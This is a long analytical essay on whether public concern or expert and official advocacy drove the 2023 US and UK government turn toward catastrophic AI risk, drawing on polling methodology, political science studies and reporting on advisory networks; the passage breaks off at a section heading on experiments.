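# Whether public opinion led or followed the 2023 government turn toward catastrophic AI risk

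## What changed in 2023 and what would count as leading or following

In 2023 the US and UK governments began to speak publicly about catastrophic AI risk, the danger that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a loss of human control. Their earlier statements about AI had mostly concerned more familiar harms, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and misinformation. Here, the "2023 turn" means this change in both statements and actions, which ran from about March to November.

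Two events show how far the tone moved. At a White House press briefing on 30 March, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy read out a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted an indefinite halt to AI development and expected that otherwise "literally everyone on Earth will die". The White House transcript records laughter, but some of it was for Doocy, who had asked whether this "does not sound good", and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, remarked on his delivery. Her answer is therefore better evidence of the tone. She pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022. Its five principles, as Fox News listed them, cover safe and effective systems, discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives, but not extinction. Eight weeks later, on 24 May, the British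 prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) describes the risks they discussed as ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats".

Part of the contrast could be national, since those were two different governments. Compared with its own earlier position, Britain moved a good deal and the United States rather less. The British government's white paper of 29 March was titled "A pro-innovation approach", and Punching Up's *The AI white paper explained* (2023) picked out of it risks to privacy, to human rights and to people in the path of a rogue AI-powered vehicle. In April, when reporters asked about an existential threat, Sunak's spokesman said, according to the Jersey Evening Post, that the government was "well aware" of the risks from artificial general intelligence,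 meaning AI that could match people at almost any task. In Washington the wording hardly changed. Jean-Pierre had said on 30 March, amid the jokes, that the administration was taking the matter "very seriously". On 31 May nobody laughed when John Kirby, who spoke for the National Security Council, was asked about human extinction, and he replied that "we're taking this extremely seriously", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). By the autumn the British position was unmistakable. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), of 26 October, Sunak announced that he was publishing an official analysis of AI's dangers, with an assessment by the intelligence agencies. At a summit at Bletchley Park the following week, governments signed a declaration that, as a witness told a House of Commons committee, covers catastrophic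 risks such as AI helping a terrorist to build a biological weapon.

### ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement

Three events come up in every version of the story, and their dates need some care.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview that anyone could try for free (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman described it that day as an "early demo of what's possible" (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). GPT-4, a more capable successor model, followed in March 2023.

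The pause letter came out later that month. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories saw it only when the institute invited them to sign. Alongside "loss of control of our civilization", the letter raises propaganda and the automation of jobs, so a person could agree with it without thinking about extinction.

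The letter is dated 22 March but became news a week later. Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) and Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) both reported it on 29 March, and on 30 March Jean-Pierre spoke of a letter "released yesterday". Someone had also broken the embargo and shared the text on social media. A poll taken on 25 March would come after the letter's printed date, but almost none of its respondents could have heard of the letter.

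The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. It is only one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for any particular policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

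Those three chief executives had been in Downing Street six days earlier, on 24 May. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of that meeting, reports that Sunak asked them why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety had not yet published the declaration. Sunak may have seen the text early, or the sources may have confused two occasions. Recollections like this one are weak evidence about who moved first, and dated documents are better where they exist.

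### What leading and following mean

The question of whether public opinion led or followed the 2023 government turn is usually put as the public against "elites", but that word covers both experts and officials, who may have moved at different times. Experts are the researchers, company heads and campaigners who claim special knowledge of AI. Officials are presidents, ministers, legislators and those who speak for them. Some experts had been writing about catastrophic AI risk for years, and the footnotes to the pause letter cite books on the subject from 2016, 2017 and 2019. Other experts disagreed. Within two days of the letter making news, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported objections from four specialists whose work the letter cites. The public could therefore have been behind some experts and still ahead of officials.

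"Opinion" also covers two things, concern and salience. Concern is the share of people who say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks them. Salience is how much the issue matters to people when nobody has prompted them, and so how likely it is to affect their vote. Concern can be high while salience is low. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the press release for the extinction statement that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". If a pollster had asked in 2018 whether it would be bad to be unprepared for a deadly pandemic, most people would presumably have said yes, but they would still have spent more time thinking about wages and hospitals.

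Electoral pressure is politicians' expectation that voters will reward or punish them over an issue. It depends mainly on the issue's salience. A member of Congress risks little by ignoring a worry that 60 percent of constituents report in a phone poll if none of them will vote on it.

Public opinion led if concern or salience rose before officials changed their position, and if officials changed partly because of that rise. It followed if concern or salience rose after experts or officials had spoken out, and because people had heard them. Both definitions require an order of events and a causal connection, and the order is easier to check. A rise in worry in June cannot have caused a statement in May, so the order can rule out some explanations, but it cannot show causation by itself. If ChatGPT alarmed everybody at once, whoever reacted fastest would appear to have led, even though nobody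 was following anybody else. Officials are also more likely to appear first, because a spokesman can react to the news the same day, while a change in public mood goes unrecorded until a pollster asks about it.

A common explanation of why governments paid so little attention to catastrophic AI risk before 2023 is that no voter cared about it. If that was the reason, the turn should have come after voters began to care. If officials moved while voters were still indifferent, then something other than the lack of votes had been holding them back, or something other than votes was enough to move them. Whether public opinion led or followed also matters to people who want governments to do more, or less, about AI, because they have to decide whether to focus on the public or on a few hundred people in Washington and London.

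### How to read a poll

Most of the evidence about the public comes from surveys, which recruit people in different ways. For a probability-based panel, the pollster draws a random sample of home addresses or telephone numbers from a list covering nearly the whole country, then invites the people there to join. For an opt-in sample, people volunteer through advertisements, websites that pay for answers, or panels that anyone can join. Opt-in polling is cheaper and faster, and much of the 2023 polling on AI was opt-in. One example is the Economist/YouGov survey, which Brewminate's *Survey trolls, opt-in polls, and the new era of survey science* identifies as an opt-in poll.

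The Pew Research Center, which runs its own probability-based panel, tested how much this matters in the summer of 2021. It gave the same questionnaire to three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples of American adults, about 5,000 people in each, and compared the results with government data on 28 facts, such as how many people smoke. The center's report, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, gives an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points.

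Pew traced much of this to people who click through a survey without reading it and tend to answer "Yes". In the opt-in samples, 8 percent of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 or 2 percent in the probability-based panels. On a question such as "Are you worried that AI could end human life?", those careless answers will be counted as fear, and if few people are actually worried, they can make up much of the total.

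Pollsters try to correct unbalanced samples by weighting, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. But according to *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024), results for some subgroups in opt-in surveys remain badly off even after weighting. All three probability-based panels in Pew's test overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because politically active people are more willing to join panels, and the opt-in samples did better on that one measure. This is a reason to be a little wary of any panel as a guide to how much ordinary voters think about a political issue. Enns and Marshall (2026) dispute Pew's ranking in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, where they argue that random recruitment no longer indicates whether a survey is accurate. They work for a firm that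 sells both kinds of survey, which is a reason for caution, though Pew also concedes that recent election polls are an exception to its rule.

A poll's margin of error covers only the uncertainty that comes from asking some people and not others. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and a result near 50 percent, that is about 3 points either way, and 95 out of 100 such samples would land within that distance of the true figure. For the difference between two polls of that size, the margin is about 4.4 points. A rise from 46 to 49 percent may therefore be due to chance, while a rise from 46 to 55 is very probably real. Weighting usually widens these margins somewhat. These margins don't include the error from a sample that is skewed to begin with. For 5,000 people the formula gives a margin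 of about 1.4 points, but Pew's opt-in samples of that size were off by four times as much on average.

Measuring a change in opinion requires putting the same question, in the same words, to the same kind of sample at least twice. People give different answers when asked if AI "threatens humanity", if they are "concerned" about it, or how likely they think extinction is, so comparing those results shows the effect of the wording as much as any change in opinion. The press release for the extinction statement refers to "growing public sentiment", but its only evidence is one poll, in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. A single poll can show that a worry is widespread, but not that it is growing. Repeating the same question also largely cancels out a steady bias. If an opt-in panel always contains about the same share of people who carelessly answer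 yes, its results will be too high every month, but the trend may still be roughly right. The order of events depends on when people answered, which can be weeks before the results appear.

### Three accounts

The Future of Life Institute has described its pause letter's relation to the public in two ways. Two days after the letter made news, the institute wrote that the letter had "given voice to a huge undercurrent of concern", which puts the public first. In September, it wrote in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", which puts the experts first.

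The claim that public opinion led and the claim that it followed both have serious defenders. On the first account, many people already feared what advanced AI might do, and governments eventually moved toward them. On the second, experts and officials raised the alarm, and the public took its view of the danger from them. A third possibility is that ChatGPT and the events of the following months alarmed voters, experts and officials at about the same time, without any group needing to be persuaded by the others.

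## The case that the public was ahead of government

On this account, governments acted in 2023 because ignoring the public's unease about advanced AI had become politically risky. This requires only that voters were worried and that politicians who wanted to keep their jobs noticed, even if voters did not understand how AI systems work or know the arguments about human extinction. Polling gives the account some initial support. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, Monmouth University found that a majority of Americans were already worried that AI might one day threaten the human race.

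Political scientists also have evidence that governments often follow the public. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) compared changes in American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion was often a "proximate cause" of policy, and that it affected policy more than policy affected opinion. They also warned against concluding that American government always responds to the public. It is hard to say whether AI met their conditions in early 2023, because the shift in opinion was only a few months old and nobody could yet know if it would last.

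### How opinion reaches officials

*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson, 1995) describes two ways public opinion can change what a government does. Voters can replace the people in office with others who want different policies. Or the people in office can anticipate how current opinion will affect them at the next election and change course beforehand, which the paper calls rational anticipation. The study found that policy responded to opinion in the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court, though to different degrees and by different routes.

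Elections cannot explain the 2023 turn. Americans voted in midterm elections on 8 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Britain had no general election between December 2019 and July 2024. The case that the public led therefore depends on rational anticipation, a process of several steps in which politicians notice public opinion and act on it because they expect it to affect the next election.

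Suppose that in February 2023 people at a congresswoman's town hall meetings begin to ask about ChatGPT. Her staff notice more letters on the subject and show her a poll in which most voters say they are worried. She is up for re-election in November 2024. By then AI might have caused a serious accident, and an opponent could ask why she had done nothing about it. A speech or a hearing takes little effort, so she arranges one, even though no one has threatened to vote against her.

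The congresswoman is responding to latent opinion, meaning views that voters do not yet act on but that politicians expect could be aroused later. A poll showing that hardly anyone ranks AI among their main concerns therefore doesn't contradict the account, which depends on how voters might feel by the next election. The account is also harder to disprove, because there is no evidence of what a politician expects unless she tells someone.

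The easiest step to take for granted is that politicians notice public opinion. Walgrave, Soroka and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting elite perceptions as mediator of elite responsiveness to public opinion*, using a 2015 survey of 410 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They showed each politician seven recent front-page stories and asked how much citizens wanted politicians to act on each one, from 0 to 10, and what the politician had done or considered doing about it, from gathering more information to writing a bill. Politicians were much more likely to act on the stories where they thought citizens wanted action. They seem to have answered fairly honestly, since the researchers found official records of 20 of the 22 parliamentary questions that Belgian members said they had asked.

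A politician's belief about the public can still be wrong. A politician who already cares about a story may assume that voters do too, in which case the belief would accompany the action without causing it. Walgrave and colleagues list other reasons why politicians and voters might agree: both may react to the same outside events, lobbyists may persuade the politicians, or the politicians may persuade the voters. All of these were possible in 2023. Still, their result means that Sunak, for example, would only have needed to believe that the British public was worried.

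### The AI Policy Institute

An organisation began promoting this view in August 2023, when Daniel Colson launched the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for rules against the most extreme risks from AI. Its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, relied on a July YouGov poll in which 62 percent of voters said they were mainly concerned about AI and 21 percent mainly excited. The institute concluded that policymakers needed to legislate to avoid being "out of touch with Americans". It reasoned, in line with rational anticipation, that politicians already had an incentive to support policies that would slow AI, since a strong majority of voters wanted this.

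But the institute's plans suggest that its founders thought the pressure still had to be built. They wrote that its mission was to use polling to channel how Americans felt about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". Voters who were already pressing lawmakers hard would have had less need of such an institute. AIPI conceded that AI was less salient than other political topics, which it attributed to the technology's moderate effects so far. It also meant to "gauge and shape public opinion", and an organisation that aims to do both has a reason to present the public as more alarmed than it is.

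The institute's polls also came too late to start the 2023 turn, though they may have pushed it further. By the August launch, Sunak had already discussed "existential threats" with the heads of three AI companies. The launch announcement itself mentions AI proposals from two senators, Chuck Schumer and Richard Blumenthal, and two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Ken Buck, so some of the lawmakers the institute hoped to press were already working on AI. Colson could still have been right that voters were ahead of most lawmakers. Such a gap can exist for a long time without any lawmaker feeling pressed to close it.

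### Who leads whom in Congress

To find out whether politicians follow the public or the reverse, researchers have to measure both very often. Surveys of what people consider the most important problem are usually monthly, and within a month each side can react to the other several times. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, instead used Twitter, where both groups wrote every day. They collected 651,116 tweets that members of the 113th Congress sent in 2013 and 2014 and used a computer model to sort them into topics. They kept 46 political issues, including gun violence, the minimum wage and Ebola, but not AI. For each day, they calculated the share of its attention that each group gave to each issue.

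In this study, "the public" means four samples of Twitter users. About 25,000 randomly chosen users in the United States represented the general public. Another 10,000, who each followed at least one of five big news outlets, represented the attentive public. The last two samples were 10,000 Democratic supporters and 10,000 Republican supporters, identified by their following at least three members of Congress from one party and none from the other.

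The researchers then used vector autoregression, a method that predicts what each group will do from its own recent past and from the recent past of all the other groups. With only two groups and one day of memory, it comes down to two equations:

Congress today = *a* + *b* × (Congress yesterday) + *c* × (public yesterday) + error

Public today = *d* + *e* × (public yesterday) + *f* × (Congress yesterday) + error

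Members of Congress tend to talk about the same things two days running, and *b* accounts for that. So *c* measures whether yesterday's public attention helps to predict today's attention in Congress, beyond what Congress's own habits would predict. The public leads if *c* is clearly above zero and *f* is close to zero, and Congress leads if the reverse is true. If both are above zero, each side follows the other to some extent. Barberá and colleagues used the previous seven days of attention and added the tweets of 36 large media outlets to account for the influence of the news.

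They found that the public and Congress influenced each other, but the public had more influence on Congress than the reverse. The table shows their estimates of how many percentage points more attention members of Congress give an issue over the 15 days after one of the groups raises its own attention by 10 points for one day.

| Group that raises its attention | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
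|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the same party | about 3 | about 3 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| General public | 2 | 1.5 |

The general public appears only slightly less influential than the attentive public in the table, but the table overstates its influence. Most people on Twitter paid so little attention to politics that a 10-point jump was unlikely. The issues the general public talked about also overlapped much less with those Congress talked about. The correlation with the general public was 0.38 for Democrats in Congress and 0.34 for Republicans, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 with their own supporters. Barberá and colleagues therefore concluded that members of Congress respond mainly to their supporters, to some extent to attentive citizens, and rarely to everyone else. Members did respond slightly more to the general public in 2014, when they faced an election, than in 2013,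 which, like 2023, was the year after an election.

Congress's weak influence on public attention lends some support to the view that the public led. When members of Congress paid more attention to an issue, Republican supporters' attention rose by only 0.75 to 1.25 points, and the general public's barely changed. This suggests that politicians could not easily have talked the public into worrying about AI. The news media had more influence. Shifts in media attention predicted later shifts in every other group's attention better than those groups' shifts predicted the media's, so a public that seems to lead Congress may itself be following the news.

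If Congress worked the same way in 2023, we could learn little from a national poll majority about the pressure members felt. Worry among Democratic or Republican activists, or among people who follow the news closely, would matter much more. AIPI stressed that voters of both parties were worried in nearly equal numbers. Such agreement makes a law easier to pass, but it does not show that either party's keenest supporters were raising the subject with their representatives.

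### Tweets about AI before ChatGPT

Purdue political scientist Schiff asked the same question about AI itself in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress. Members sent about 1.1 million tweets in those years, so AI accounted for roughly one in 750.

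The main result concerns weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation above average. A standard deviation is the typical variation around an average, so these weeks were busy but not extraordinary. In such a week, Congress as a whole sent only 1.49 more tweets about AI than usual. Schiff gives the weekly average for Congress as 6.66, which makes this an increase of 22.4 percent. That average may be a little low, since 1,477 tweets over three years come to about 9.4 a week, and on that base the increase would be 16 percent. If there were no real connection between public and congressional tweeting, a result this strong would turn up only about 3 times in 1,000.

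The 22.4 percent comes from a simpler model than vector autoregression. The model compares the public and Congress within the same week, so it cannot show who spoke first. Schiff infers that the influence was mostly one-sided because the effect of Congress on the public is only 2.4 percent, but this difference is weak evidence. In a basic same-week regression, the predicted change in one series is *r* × *s*, where *r* is the correlation between the two series and *s* is the standard deviation of the series being predicted. The correlation is the same in both directions, so the percentage for Congress will be larger if its handful of tweets varies more, relative to its average, than the public's 31,000 or so a week. Schiff's model also corrects for trends, so the symmetry is not exact, but the two effects have similar statistical significance (*p* = 0.003 and *p* = 0.002), as one would expect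 if both reflected a single correlation.

The vector autoregression is better evidence. With two weeks of lags, earlier tweeting by the public accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's tweeting about AI, and earlier coverage in the *New York Times* accounted for another 4 to 5 percent. Congress's tweeting accounted for hardly any of the variation in the public's. The public's lead is modest and looks fragile, because when Schiff left out the current week and predicted Congress's tweets only from the public's tweets one, two or three weeks earlier, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. If the public did lead, it was probably by days.

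A shared cause might also produce a lead of a few days. For example, enthusiasts might tweet about a new AI system on the day a company unveils it, while a senator's office might take until later in the week to approve a statement. Schiff did not include such events in the models and cautions against a causal reading. Barberá and colleagues likewise call their analysis descriptive.

### What people were tweeting about

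Schiff also sorted the tweets by how they presented AI. A busy week of public tweets about innovation and the economy was associated with 20.2 percent more such tweets from Congress. For tweets about ethics, the increase was 13.1 percent, or 0.26 extra tweets on a base of 1.98, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.149). Congress sent only 413 tweets about the ethics of AI in three years, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

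The ethics category is the closest in the data to catastrophic AI risk, but it is only a loose proxy. Schiff identified it with a list of words that includes "human control", "humanity", "threat" and "safe", alongside "privacy", "bias" and "unemployment". Tweets about killer machines and unfair credit scores would both count, so we cannot tell from the study whether members of Congress would have listened to people who feared extinction.

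Over the three years, ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of Congress's tweets about AI, but only from about 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent of the public's. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an anxious public pushed complacent politicians to act. Judging by these tweets, members of Congress became interested in the dangers of AI while the people using the hashtag were still mostly interested in its commercial promise.

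Those people were not representative of the electorate. They cared enough about AI to use its hashtag, and Schiff notes that Twitter users tend to be younger, more educated, more urban and more often male than the population. Schiff defends the sample because such people are also more likely to vote and to contact their representatives. That is a fair reply if the question is whom politicians hear from, but it does not help with the 2023 claim, which concerns the worries of people who had perhaps never thought about AI before ChatGPT. They may have been uneasy in 2019 without leaving any trace on Twitter.

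The data also stop almost three years before ChatGPT. In 2019, AI was still a specialist subject, so a member of Congress could more easily ignore it. By the spring of 2023, constituents were using it at home and at work, which would give politicians more reason to listen to them. But politicians may equally have been using it themselves and not needed constituents to tell them about it.

### What the account predicts for 2023

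If the public was ahead of the British government, concern or salience should have risen before Sunak met the AI companies on 24 May, and preferably before his spokesman discussed the risks of artificial general intelligence in April. Washington's turn has no single date, but the rise should have been visible by the spring. A high level of worry in January is not enough, because if just as many people had been worried for years, their worry cannot explain why governments moved in 2023 and not in 2021.

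If the public led the government, officials should also have known that public concern was rising. They would probably have mentioned polls, constituents' letters or anxious party members in speeches, in committee hearings or when later recalling how they made their decisions. If they did not, that would be only weak evidence against this account, because politicians like to say that they acted on principle.

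If public opinion led government, elected politicians should have moved before civil servants and appointed advisers, who don't face election. The politicians' policies should also have partly matched what voters wanted. Most voters in AIPI's poll wanted AI development to slow down, so an American government that warned of catastrophe but did nothing to slow development would probably have been responding to someone other than voters. If few voters ranked AI among their main concerns in 2023, the account has to rely on latent opinion, and there should be some sign that politicians expected AI to matter in the 2024 elections.

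## The case that experts and officials led and the public followed

On this account, a few hundred scientists, company heads and policy specialists raised the alarm about catastrophic AI risk and persuaded officials directly. The public then grew worried because it heard experts and officials warn of the danger. The first claim could be true without the second. Experts may have won over Sunak, for instance, while voters' views of AI stayed much the same.

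### How people take their views from others

Most people cannot judge for themselves whether an AI system could escape human control. They may instead take their view from elite cues, which are signals from experts, politicians or other prominent people. The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of this process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues, so they answer a pollster's question by drawing on whatever ideas come to mind most easily.

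In Zaller's receive-accept-sample model, people first have to receive a message, and those more engaged with an issue are more likely to do so, as the teaching handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains. They then accept the message unless it conflicts with their political leanings and they know enough to notice. When a pollster calls, they average across the ideas most accessible at that moment, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, and recent ideas are more accessible than old ones.

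Suppose a pollster asks a retired teacher in June 2023 whether AI worries her. In February she would have thought of a poem ChatGPT wrote for her granddaughter, and perhaps of a film about killer robots. Now she also remembers hearing on the radio that famous scientists had compared AI to nuclear war. Two of the three things she thinks of are worrying, compared with one of two before, so she is more likely to say yes. She has not examined the scientists' arguments, and her worry may fade once radio coverage shifts to other topics.

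The chance that a message affects someone is the chance that they hear it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have. On a familiar party-political issue, people who follow politics closely are more likely to hear a message but less likely to accept it. In an invented example, a person who ignores politics has a 10 percent chance of hearing a message and an 80 percent chance of accepting it, or 8 percent overall. A moderately attentive person has a 50 percent chance of each, or 25 percent overall, and a keen partisan has chances of 90 and 20 percent, or 18 percent overall, so the moderately attentive person is the most likely to change. But in the spring of 2023 AI was not yet a party issue, so even well-informed people had little partisan reason to reject a warning. If experts were leading the public, worry should have risen most among people who follow the news closely.

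Politicians can also give cues. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Lenz compared citizens' views before and after campaigns, wars and other upheavals. He found that voters rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them on an issue, even when the issue became prominent. Often they picked a politician first and then adopted that politician's views. If this happened with AI, voters who liked Sunak would have begun to worry after hearing him talk about it, and his opponents would have been slower to do so. That probably explains little of what happened in 2023. Sunak was "deeply unpopular" by October, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), and the White House hardly mentioned extinction. Scientists and company heads are a more plausible source of cues.

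In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) stood by his model but conceded that he had paid too little attention to opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. He also saw an awkward implication in Lenz's work, that people repeat their party's position to pollsters but give it little weight when they vote. If the same is true of cues from scientists, those cues could produce much concern about AI in polls but hardly any electoral pressure.

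Zaller added that politicians often choose their message based on what they think the public will want. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls at the time did not show that the public was so deeply committed to preventing this. Similarly, if Sunak spoke about extinction because he expected voters to care about it soon, he would seem to be leading the public while following its latent opinion.

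### Getting an issue onto the government's agenda

Cobb, Ross and Ross (1976), in *Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process*, describe three ways an issue can reach decision-makers. In the "outside initiative" model, groups with little access to officials have to arouse the public first. In the "mobilization" model, political leaders take up an issue and then campaign for the public support they need to carry out their plans. In the "inside access" model, leaders or people close to them put the issue on the agenda directly and neither need nor want a wider public debate.

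The case that the public led most resembles the outside initiative model. Under the mobilization model, we would expect Sunak to have adopted the issue and then tried to win voters over because he needed their support for a law or a large budget. Under the inside access model, we would expect private briefings and unpublished proposals.

Sunak did make a public speech in October, but he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", so he had no bill that needed support. After the summit, Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023) that the prime minister could call it a success, "though voters aren't likely to notice". That does not sound like a successful mobilization. The pause letter and the extinction statement do not fit the inside access model either, because the people behind them wanted publicity, even though some signatories could have got a meeting with a minister.

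The clearest example of inside access comes from Washington. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, emailed several people a detailed plan to require licences for advanced AI. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), he wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties", and he asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". A RAND spokesman said this was because the document was not final, which may well be true. Dozens of congressional staff thus had the plan weeks before the extinction statement, without any involvement from voters.

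### Who reached officials, and when

Experts already had access to Congress before the 2023 turn, but many of them used it to discuss issues other than catastrophic risk. *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse* (Goba, 2023), published in February, described a group of 32 members that linked Congress to academics and industry. One of them, Jay Obernolte, said he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the biggest risks of AI were not "evil robots with red laser eyes". A Microsoft executive said after several days of meetings with members and officials that they had talked about jobs, national security and the values of society. Access alone did not get Congress talking about catastrophe. Obernolte's remark also suggests that some of his colleagues were already thinking about killer robots six weeks before the pause letter made news. They could have got that idea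 from films or constituents as easily as from scientists.

By spring, people with a darker message were also reaching Congress. Alstott sent out his plan in April, and Sam Altman testified in May and called for more regulation. In September, Alstott told a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially those involving biology. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which implies that he was already frightened before they spoke.

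Some advisers worked inside congressional offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places technology specialists in government and pays their salaries. Its first money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder long concerned about catastrophic AI risk and financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico found that by October Horizon fellows were working for Senator Blumenthal and for Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Photographs show at least two of the fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September. Young's office said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. The reporting is good evidence of where the fellows worked in the autumn, but much weaker evidence of what they had told senators in the spring, when the turn began.

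The evidence about the White House is thinner. Jason Matheny had overseen the Biden administration's policy on technology and national security, and Alstott had worked with him at the White House. By April 2023 both were at RAND, which Matheny headed. So people who took catastrophic risk seriously had held influential White House jobs while the administration was saying nothing in public about extinction.

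In Britain the route to government was shorter. Governments had no regular channel to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who also held government posts, thought he could provide one. TIME says he was on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI firms and helped design the government's new AI taskforce in spring 2023. The government announced the taskforce in April with £100 million, initially to develop AI models, according to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* (2023). After Sunak met the three company heads on 24 May, the UK Government said that the taskforce would advance "approaches to AI safety" and that the companies would work closely with it. Silicon UK noted that this was the first time the prime minister had publicly acknowledged an existential threat from AI.

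Two politically experienced observers later explained Sunak's change of position without mentioning voters. Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on AI legislation, told ITPro Today that Sunak began to give serious warnings only after the March letter, and that until then everyone in Britain "was asleep at the wheel". Tudorache was defending the European Union's stricter approach at the time, so he had a reason to portray Britain as slow to act. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said that Sunak chose existential risk for the summit because other forums, such as the G7 group of rich democracies, were already working on other AI issues. But the same report says that people in Britain saw the push on AI regulation as an attempt to improve Sunak's image before an election, so it does not rule out that voters influenced him.

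### Whether a small network manufactured the alarm

Some critics accept that experts led officials and consider it a scandal. Spiked (2023), a British online magazine, argued that billionaires' money had made a fringe movement respectable and that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". In Washington, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the AI Bill of Rights that Jean-Pierre cited in March, told Politico that the fear of catastrophe was "speculative science fiction". He also objected that Open Philanthropy's influence was "all kind of hidden". Open Philanthropy's grants were large. It gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, some months before the extinction statement, and gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk in the same month that Alstott sent out his plan.

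Fortune (2023) went further, describing the funder as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". This seems too strong, since Politico took many of the fellows' placements from Horizon's own website. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied to the critics that the programme pursues no particular policy, does not choose fellows for their beliefs about AI and does not send them to particular offices. Part of this reply is in tension with an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity. RAND said that its funders had no influence on its findings, and the offices of Blumenthal and Heinrich said that the senators made their own decisions.

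The dispute continued in November 2025, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar charge and an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its view of the risks. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers a different criticism, from the journal *Nature*, which had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The paper argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a reason for governments to pay attention, but it doesn't show who got them to do so.

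The main problem with the charge that the concern was manufactured is timing. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to a Georgetown University think tank on technology before it opened in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces British concern about catastrophic risk to about 2012, yet the government's policy in 2022 was still to regulate lightly. If money and well-placed advisers had been enough, governments should have started talking about catastrophe years earlier. More likely, the network had people and proposals ready when ChatGPT made officials want advice. Both supporters and critics told Politico that the network had grown largely because Washington had so few staff with technical knowledge.

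### Experiments on whether warnings change minds

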